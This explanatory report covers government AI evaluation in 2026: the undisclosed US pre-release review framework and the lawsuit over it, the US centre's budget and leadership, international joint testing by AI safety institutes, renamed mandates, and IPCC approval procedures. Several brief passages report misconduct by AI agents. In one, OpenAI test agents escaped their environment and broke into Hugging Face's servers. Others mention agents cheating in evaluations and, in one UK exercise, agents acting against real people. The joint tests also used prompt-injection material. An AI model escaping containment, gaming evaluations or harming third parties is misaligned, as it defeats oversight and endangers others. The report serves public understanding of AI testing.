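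An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, though Liu considers the delay manageable. The proposal would help most with technical mistakes, such as a broken task or a badly chosen threshold. It would help less with political pressure, because the laboratories depend on government contracts and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The public would learn the criteria for trusted partners but still not the test results.

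### The framework nobody outside could read

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but did not release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an official would not tell reporters what it contained or who had seen it. The next day White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

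Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those abilities or risks. During the government's review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage is more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

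The framework leaves out open models, which might help explain why the centre could still report on GLM-5.2, though that report came out two weeks before the framework was complete.

Companies outside the meetings complained that if the government helps choose who gets early access to the strongest models, they can't try to meet criteria they don't know. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warning that officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

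### The lawsuit and the refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. It said it wanted only the rules of the process, not the classified benchmark or the threshold. These rules included the text of the framework, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement.

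In the complaint, Protect Democracy compared the government's silence with the response to an incident at OpenAI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. Protect Democracy argued that people working to prevent another escape could not know whether the government's reviews tested for that risk.

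In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

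The government did have to supply an index of what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified national security information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal communications.

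The claim that the document is classified is hard to reconcile with an official's comment to reporters on 3 August. Asked about the framework, the official said that things being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified the text later, or the official may have been wrong. The exemption for internal communications also fits poorly, because it mainly protects advice and drafts, and courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide final rules they apply to others. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not such a rule.

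### Leadership, budget and the White House

The centre was in a weak position to resist any of this. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story of 8 November that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

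Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but said Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks.

Critics feared that the White House could change or play down the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, a serious argument given its budget of $10 million a year. The UK institute also answers to ministers and still publishes unflattering results, so closeness to political leaders does not by itself determine what the public sees.

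However, American safeguards against interference have weakened. Wang (2026) revealed in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that in August the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the centre, removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The change followed a dispute over a report from the Census Bureau, another part of the department. It removes one of the rules that staff could have cited if someone tried to alter a finding about AI, though it is not evidence that anyone has done so.

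### The case for secrecy and the case against

Test results can help attackers. In the GLM-5.2 report, the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. This finding is useful to a company deciding whether to adopt the model and to a criminal deciding how to phrase a request. Z.ai can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

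Classified tests can also draw on what the NSA knows about foreign hackers' methods but can't publish without revealing how it found out. A benchmark based on that knowledge could come closer to real attacks than the puzzles in public tests. Secret tasks are also harder for developers to train on, which is one reason evaluators keep some tests private. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepted that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. Companies may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets.

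The main problem with withholding results is that outsiders can't find mistakes. Testers do make them. The UK institute, for example, accidentally set tasks that were impossible. Readers of the DeepSeek evaluation could see that the centre had partly estimated the cyber score and could ask how much this mattered. If the NSA's benchmark relies on a similar estimate, only people with security clearance will know. An error could make a dangerous model look harmless, or delay a harmless one while a competitor goes ahead.

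The reasons for secrecy are strong for the test tasks, the intelligence behind them and the details of successful attacks. They are weaker for overall scores, since AI companies publish many cyber scores themselves and the UK institute reports results for named models while withholding dangerous details. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners seems unlikely to help anyone attack a computer.

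## What the international network of institutes agrees on

On 13 February 2026, the US centre and its counterparts from eight other countries and the European Union published eight agreed practices for testing AI models and five questions on which they did not agree.

These governments regulate AI in very different ways. The EU has a binding AI Act, while Britain and the United States rely mainly on voluntary agreements with developers. They could endorse the same text because it advises on how to run a test and doesn't require anyone to run one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had given its members similar freedom when it began in San Francisco. Its mission statement attaches "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to each of its four priorities.

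### Ten members, and China outside

Different kinds of organisation represent the network's ten members. Britain's is a research institute with no power over companies, and the American one is part of a standards agency. The AI Office represents the EU and also enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Canada and France built their institutes out of existing institutions. Australia joined before it had an institute but has since set one up, which contributed to the network's latest guidance, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The other members are Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

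Britain became coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the network also took its present name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator as helping to shape the common work, with no authority over the other members. The San Diego meeting and the next large one, in Seoul in July 2026, took place alongside major machine-learning conferences so that researchers and companies could take part.

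The members do not all want the same thing from the network. MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* reported that they agreed in Canada in July 2025 to keep working together although their national policies were diverging. The British announcement of the February list spoke of building trust in AI. The American announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), added that the US centre took part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

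The network's founders left China out, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. At that summit, leading Chinese universities and research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though several of its member institutions did. The paper found its leaders' claim of government support credible but could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship to the state, so the official status of anything it publishes is also unclear.

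CnAISDA does not belong to the network but has contact with its members. People from the British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations to an AI conference in Shanghai attended CnAISDA's workshop there in July 2026, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. At the workshop, the computer scientist Andrew Yao called for open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations, which would fit easily into the network's own list.

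But China is also building separate bodies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of CnAISDA's founding institutions started its own international initiative on evaluation that month, and that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. China could end up measuring models much as the network does but discussing the results elsewhere.

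### One model, three scores

The first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes shows why its members began by working on testing methods. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

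| Institute | School maths | Reading comprehension (F1) | Approach to the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The maths gap arose because the three teams differed in how long they let the model reason and in how their software picked the final answer out of the text. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After they compared code and transcripts, Singapore's score rose by more than six points on the same model and questions.

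No bug explains the gap in reading comprehension. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The American team had spent more time improving its prompts and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. Its score is better evidence of what the model can do with skilled prompting, while the British score may be closer to what a casual user gets. If the two institutes had published their scores separately and without explanation, they would have seemed to disagree about the model.

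### Different languages and laws

The second exercise ran until February 2025 and involved nine members, all except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in every language, Japan and Australia ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin, and the participating institutes judged the answers in languages they knew.

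On average, the human judges accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

National law affected what counted as a harmful answer. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian rules, under which T. S. Eliot's poems have been out of copyright since 2016. A prompt about *The Waste Land*, meant to test whether the models respected copyright, was therefore invalid. A French judge thought an answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while an English judge thought a very similar answer was not. More careful programming would not remove that kind of disagreement, because it is about when an answer becomes harmful.

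The members also had a language model mark the answers. On one set of 400 Japanese answers from one model, it agreed with the human judges about acceptability 90% of the time. But it caught only 41 of the 81 answers that the humans found unacceptable. All its mistakes were unacceptable answers that it marked as acceptable, so a test that relied on it would have made the tested model look safer than it was.

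### Joint tests of agents

The same nine members tested agents in a third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that, of the two models tested, one passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the other 23%.

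An agent could pass without being cautious. In Farsi, both models did better than in English on some tasks where the user's request was harmless, including some with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent read. The Canadian team investigated and concluded that the agents were worse in Farsi at using the tools they would have needed to do harm. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

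Britain led the cyber tests and ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). They gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set affected the results most, while rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference.

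Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely helped either. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and the UK institute's 2026 work on larger computing budgets suggests they were right. Higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's, though the report's analysis and summary are inconsistent about which one.

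The testers also found faults in their own set-up. On one puzzle set, a keyword search found signs of missing files or similar errors in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The puzzles were still solvable, but the scores may have been too low.

Readers can't use either of the later exercises to compare products. The members named the two models in the language tests without saying which earned which score, and did not name the agents. They wanted to learn how to test, and treated the scores as secondary.

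### Eight practices and five open questions

The February list came out of the San Diego meeting. The table lists the practices, using some of the wording from the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

| Practice | How firmly the members put it |
|---|---|
| Decide the purpose before testing | "evaluators need to specify" |
| Publish methods so that others can repeat the test | "should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable" |
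| Fit the test to its purpose, such as best or typical performance | "should aim to estimate model performance realistically" |
| Check results for errors, for example by reading transcripts | "should use quality assurance processes" |
| Report each evaluation separately | "should describe each evaluation separately" |
| Explain the main findings to non-specialists | "should be comprehensible" |
| Make results robust and state the uncertainty | "should take steps" |
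| Take account of languages and cultures | "should consider" |

The members use their firmest wording, "need to", for the least controversial practice. They only ask evaluators to consider different languages, even though the joint tests had found real differences between them. NIST called the agreement a "preliminary consensus".

The members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but did not agree on how. They also did not settle what an evaluator with little money should test first, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or how flexible a reporting template should be.

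They also left open whether evaluations should use risk models, as the UK institute tries to do. This is the most important gap. Participants in the discussions pointed out that many evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. Ten governments could agree that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and still have no common way to estimate the risk to a hospital's computers.

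By the Seoul meeting, three members had published their own answers to some of the questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and France about priorities. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as dangerous biological data and ways to defeat safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists no paper on risk models.

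### The guidance of July 2026

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in time for Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators who run automated tests with existing sets of questions. It builds on a draft by the US centre, although the centre had taken no part in the second and third joint tests.

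Several recommendations address problems that came up in the joint tests. Evaluators should check an automated judge against human judgements, keep full records of every run and try a few questions before starting a large test. They should also compare their early results with the developer's published scores, since a big difference may mean the model isn't running properly.

One recommendation is that evaluators set aside two to five questions for a first look, use 70% to 80% of the question set to adjust their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Like the UK institute's separate practice tasks, this guards against tuning the prompts and settings to the questions used for scoring.

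But setting aside part of a question set for tuning makes the final score less precise. A set of 200 questions might leave 50 for the final test. If the model gets half of those right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 37% to 63%, compared with 43% to 57% for all 200. The members call the percentages for the split a rule of thumb and note that a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning.

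In most countries, what the network agrees on is only advice. It could matter more in the EU, because the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the AI Office oversees the companies that sign the code.

The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. It also does not cover how to interpret results, although the members named shared approaches to interpretation as an aim in 2024.

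### Agreement on measurement before agreement on risk

The members have agreed on a good deal about how to measure models, but their joint tests and guidance contain no joint finding on how large any AI risk is.

Other sciences have also started with measurement. Doctors began using X-rays within months of their discovery in 1895, and many machine operators developed burns and cancers. Some judged the dose by how red the skin became. In 1928 an international congress in Stockholm adopted a common unit, the röntgen, and set up a committee on protection, which recommended its first dose limit in 1934. Today's limit for workers is more than twenty times lower, and scientists still argue about the effects of very small doses. The common unit let researchers compare their evidence and correct the limit, although it did not establish how much radiation was dangerous.

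Climate science has a similar history. Weather services began to standardise their observations internationally at a congress in Vienna in 1873. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar used temperature records from around the world to argue that the planet was warming, but most scientists did not accept that people were the main cause until decades later.

These cases support the network's choice to start with testing methods. If two institutes can get results nine points apart on a reading test, a joint statement about cyberattacks or biological weapons would rely on numbers that the signatories might not be able to reproduce.

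AI testing is harder to standardise than radiation measurement. Test questions stop being useful once most models can answer them, while the röntgen meant the same in 1950 as it did in 1930. The maths questions in the 2024 pilot were probably already too easy. The network took 20 months to produce guidance on some of the simplest tests. In the month that guidance appeared, agents in one of the UK institute's exercises acted against real people and organisations.

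Besides the problem of method, members need their governments to agree. The UK institute and the US centre published a joint finding on how Kimi K3 compared with American models, so members can report results together when their governments want them to. But a finding on risk would require ten governments to agree on which harms count and how likely they are, and the US centre has said it will use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests.

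A more modest next step would be a joint score for a named model, with a margin of error that all ten members accept. After Seoul, they planned to work on further guidance, particularly on agents. For that, they will first have to decide how to tell whether an agent passed a test because it is safe or only because it is incompetent.

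## How names and mandates decide which risks are counted

In December 2026 the UK institute could report that OpenAI's newest models break into a simulated company network, because cyberattacks are part of its remit. It is unlikely to report whether the same models treat job applicants unfairly, because the government removed bias from its remit in February 2025. Someone who looks for an official finding on AI and discrimination and sees none from the institute could wrongly conclude there is nothing to worry about.

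Governments make such choices when they write a body's mandate, the list of its assigned tasks. The table compares mandates before and after each recent change.

| Body and date | Before | After | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | AI Safety Institute; social harms such as discrimination included | AI Security Institute; weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Bias and freedom of speech |
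| US centre, June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute; standards for safety and security, ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; "demonstrable risks", foreign models, American dominance of standards | "Safety" in the name; authenticating content |
| Network, December 2025 | Network of AI Safety Institutes | Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | "Safety" in the name |
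| International Report, February 2026 | Risks of general-purpose AI | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI | Bias, environmental effects, privacy, copyright |
| US centre, autumn 2026 | "AI systems" | "SI systems" | Nothing of substance |

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name in February 2025. The government said the name should reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. It also added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* likewise describes the change as a sign that the institute would concentrate on national security.

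Kyle also promised that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of bias, since the 2023 founding paper had listed discrimination among the harms to examine. He may have meant that the institute had done so little on bias that dropping it would make no practical difference.

The American change went further. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). According to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*, the order also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and set up a way to undo agency actions taken under President Biden's AI order. Trump's order used "bias" to mean political slant, whereas AI researchers had mostly used it for systems that treat some groups of people worse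 than others.

When Howard Lutnick renamed the US centre that June, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. NIST still publishes the mandate he gave the centre almost word for word, directing it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are reasonable priorities, but "demonstrable" leaves less room for a risk such as loss of control, where much of the evidence comes from how AI systems behave in laboratory tests and from arguments about future systems.

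The mandate also added the tasks of looking for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models, and of representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, the centre tested for propaganda and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The mandate contains no matching task for political slant in American models, so the centre's reports are a poor basis for comparing the two countries' models on slant in general.

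The network gave a milder reason for its new name, with UKTN reporting that members wanted the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. All ten members stayed, and the network did not formally drop any subject from its agenda. But its February 2026 list and July guidance are about how to evaluate models. They do not cover the detection of AI-generated content, for which members and other funders had pledged more than $11 million at the 2024 launch.

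### The narrower International Report

The International Report kept its name but dropped more subjects than any of the renamed bodies did. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues list bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts among the subjects they left out. The 2025 edition also had separate sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, and the 2026 edition has neither.

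Bengio decided on the narrower scope after "extensive consultation". He wanted to complement the UN panel, and he argued that a careful synthesis is most useful where uncertainty is high, as it is for risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The argument is sound, but it ranks risks by how new and uncertain they are, and a well-understood harm can affect more people than an uncertain one.

Drawing the boundary also takes some judgement. The 2026 edition still covers jobs and human autonomy, which are not narrow security questions. It leaves out environmental effects, even though it notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. One possible defence is that data centres use energy because of their size, regardless of what their models can do, so the harm does not come from the frontier of capabilities. That follows from the report's definition,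 but a definition based on the frontier of AI investment would have included environmental effects.

### The order to say "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It requires federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to the sentence quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Statutes, regulations, contracts and documents already issued keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

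Trump had proposed the name at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation. Leaders from six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed the order. The old term, "artificial intelligence", dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop.

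The order gives SI the existing federal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter fits that description. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, therefore calls the immediate change linguistic and warns organisations that they will have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of SI and say what should happen to references to AI in existing statutes.

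Some agencies moved quickly. The day after Trump signed, NIST changed the heading of a topic page that had been online since 2017, although NIST's *Super intelligence* still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under the new heading. By 12 October the US centre had its third name. Drawing on internal documents and recordings, Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that senior NASA officials pressed staff to speed up changes to communications and digital systems, and that some employees were worried.

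Other departments mixed the terms. In early December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied. But a State Department page described a supply-chain programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. An Energy Department announcement of awards for "Super Intelligence for science" listed 12 projects from its Office of Science, half of them with "AI" in their names. These pages don't necessarily breach the order, which gives agencies no deadline for switching, according to Inside the Suits.

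The president can't impose the term "SI" outside the executive branch, though he has called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence.

### Whether the new name is accurate

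Lieu's objection depends on the older meaning of "superintelligence", which researchers and AI companies generally use for an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. *Super Intelligence* (Croxton, 2026) described the president's choice as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Some experts consider it "more aspirational than accurate" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

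The order justifies the term by stating that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defended the term to Giella, saying it acknowledges where the technology is already heading. This reasoning has some force for the strongest models, which outscore people with doctorates on the UK institute's biology questions, an ability the word "artificial" doesn't convey. But the order applies the name to every system that meets the legal definition of AI, including spam filters, which no one argues surpass the human mind.

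The double meaning of "superintelligence" could make risk claims harder to interpret. The bill that two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, describe in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Federal agencies, meanwhile, are making awards to advance Super Intelligence, and most of what they fund would be legal under the bill. If a future federal report concluded that "SI systems" were generally safe, readers would need to check whether it meant ordinary software or the models that worry Sanders and Casar.

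### Did the findings change with the names?

A strong version of the claim about official language is that a body's name determines its findings. If so, its tests, staff or results should change when it is renamed.

The UK institute mostly kept studying the same risks after it was renamed in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks cyber and biology scores from before the change to well after it. The report also covers self-replication, which belongs more to the older concern about loss of control than to security in the ordinary sense. It includes a survey in which about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, so the institute continued to study some social effects. Bias is the clear exception, and the government had excluded it explicitly rather than leaving staff to infer this from the name.

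The autumn 2026 renaming of the US centre is a cleaner test, because its list of tasks stayed nearly the same. NIST's page for the centre still includes the July assessment of GLM-5.2 under the previous name, along with research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Officials had reportedly told the centre in June to pause its public reports, but it released the GLM-5.2 assessment anyway. The new name can't have caused that instruction, which came more than three months earlier.

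The White House was already taking control of the centre before Trump proposed the new term, although staff left around the time of the renaming. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre.

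The renaming of June 2025 is harder to interpret, because the president, the policy and the mandate had all changed within the same few months. The centre shifted from testing American models to testing Chinese ones after the renaming, which is consistent with the name having had an effect. But the last published test of an American model from the earlier period dates from December 2024, before any of these changes. Most likely, a new government wanted different work and chose a name to match.

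Names may still have slower effects. A researcher who studies discrimination is probably less likely to apply to a "Security Institute", and over several years that could change which tests its staff think to propose. Nobody appears to have measured this. For now, a mandate is a much better guide than a name to what a body will study. The International Report, for example, dropped four subjects without changing its title.

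### The case for a narrow mandate

An institute that tried to cover every harm would cover most of them badly. Even the UK institute, which is much better funded than the US centre, needs weeks of specialist work for its most thorough tests. It makes sense for both to concentrate on tests that few others can run. University researchers can check a released model for bias, but they rarely get access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, or advice from people who know how real weapons programmes work.

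Other public bodies cover some of what the institutes leave out. In Britain, the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law and can require companies to hand over information, a power the UK institute lacks. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law but has no laboratory for testing frontier models. The UK institute's narrow remit may therefore leave only a small gap in oversight of privacy but a larger one in oversight of bias.

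The defence holds only if another body covers the dropped subjects in time. The International Report dropped the four subjects in February 2026, and the UN panel, which has a wider scope, published only a preliminary report that July. For the five months in between, the latest report from either body to deal with bias or copyright was the January 2025 edition of the International Report. That edition was already more than a year old, in a field where the UK institute's test scores could change greatly within a year.

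In the United States, limited resources explain only part of what happened. The order of January 2025 called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The plan, published that July, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to decide which risks to manage. Having too few testers is a good reason for an institute not to run its own tests for bias, but it doesn't justify removing a subject from guidance that NIST had already written.

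## How the IPCC gets governments to approve climate findings

The IPCC involves governments more deeply than any of the AI bodies does. Its member governments decide what a report will cover before scientists write it, and they also agree on the wording of each summary.

A full assessment takes six to eight years. One working group produces a volume on the physical climate, a second on impacts and adaptation, and a third on mitigation, which means limiting emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* puts the scale of the work at 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments.

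### From the outline to the final draft

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's bureau nominate the experts, and the bureau, a board that the governments elect, chooses among them. The governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and agree on its outline, schedule and budget.

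Governments can dispute even a report's outline. Hughes (2024) recounts in *The Politics of Approval* that when governments planned the 2014 report on mitigation, many developed countries wanted the authors to assess the division of the world into developed and developing countries. The larger emitters resisted any chapter heading that would have encouraged such an assessment.

Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors. The bureau selects them and may add experts it knows from their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports. Even so, 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments came from 14 countries, and about a third came from the United States, Germany and Britain.

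The authors send their first draft to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. The second draft goes to experts and governments. The authors must respond to every comment. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the responses. Governments can comment again in writing on the short summary before they meet to approve it.

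Crippa and Bayer (2026) studied governments' comments on the latest summary on mitigation and found that a comment was more likely to succeed when the section it addressed had authors from the same country. They see this as a source of bias. It may also be that a government's experts and the authors from that country have read the same studies and noticed the same mistakes.

### What governments commit themselves to

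The IPCC uses three terms for its governments' endorsement, and they cover very different amounts of scrutiny.

| Term | Text | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summary for Policymakers | Discuss and agree it line by line |
| Adoption | Longer part of the synthesis report; overview chapters of reports on methods | Endorse it section by section |
| Acceptance | Full report, including its Technical Summary | Agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line |

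The full volumes are too long for a meeting to go through, and each cover must state that the volume was accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail". After acceptance, authors may make only minor editorial changes and changes needed to match the approved summary (IPCC, 2024). Governments can therefore affect the chapters indirectly through the summary, but authors must list the resulting changes in writing.

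An approval session usually lasts about five days. Staff project the summary onto a screen, and delegates work through it while each section's authors sit on the podium to explain the evidence. When delegates can't agree, the chair sends the governments concerned and the authors to a smaller "contact group" to work out the wording.

Under the written rules, the leading authors "should be consulted" on whether the summary matches the report. In practice they have more power, because they judge whether each proposed change fits the chapters and can refuse one that doesn't. But they can't keep a sentence that governments won't approve. A government can therefore remove a true statement much more easily than it can insert a false one, so a finding's absence from the summary is poor evidence that scientists doubt it.

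One government can hold up the text for hours. But the rules allow the panel to record dissent when it can't reach consensus, which puts pressure on a lone objector. At a 1995 session in Madrid, Saudi Arabia objected to wording that a contact group had agreed in its absence. According to Hughes, it gave way when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

### Berlin, 2014

The best-documented case of governments removing material comes from the April 2014 session on mitigation in Berlin. The draft summary showed how emissions had grown from 1970 to 2010 in the World Bank's four country income groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high). The dispute over these groups took up practically the whole week, according to *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting*, Raman's account for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries.

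Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015. Under the existing UN climate convention, a fixed list of developed countries had to take the lead in cutting emissions. Figures sorted by income would have drawn attention to fast-growing emissions in countries outside that list and strengthened the case for asking more of those countries.

China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and others objected partly to the method, which kept each country in one income group for all 40 years regardless of its income at the time. China, for example, counted as upper-middle income throughout, although the World Bank had classed it as low-income for most of the 1990s. These countries also said openly that the categories were politically sensitive and could hurt them in the negotiations.

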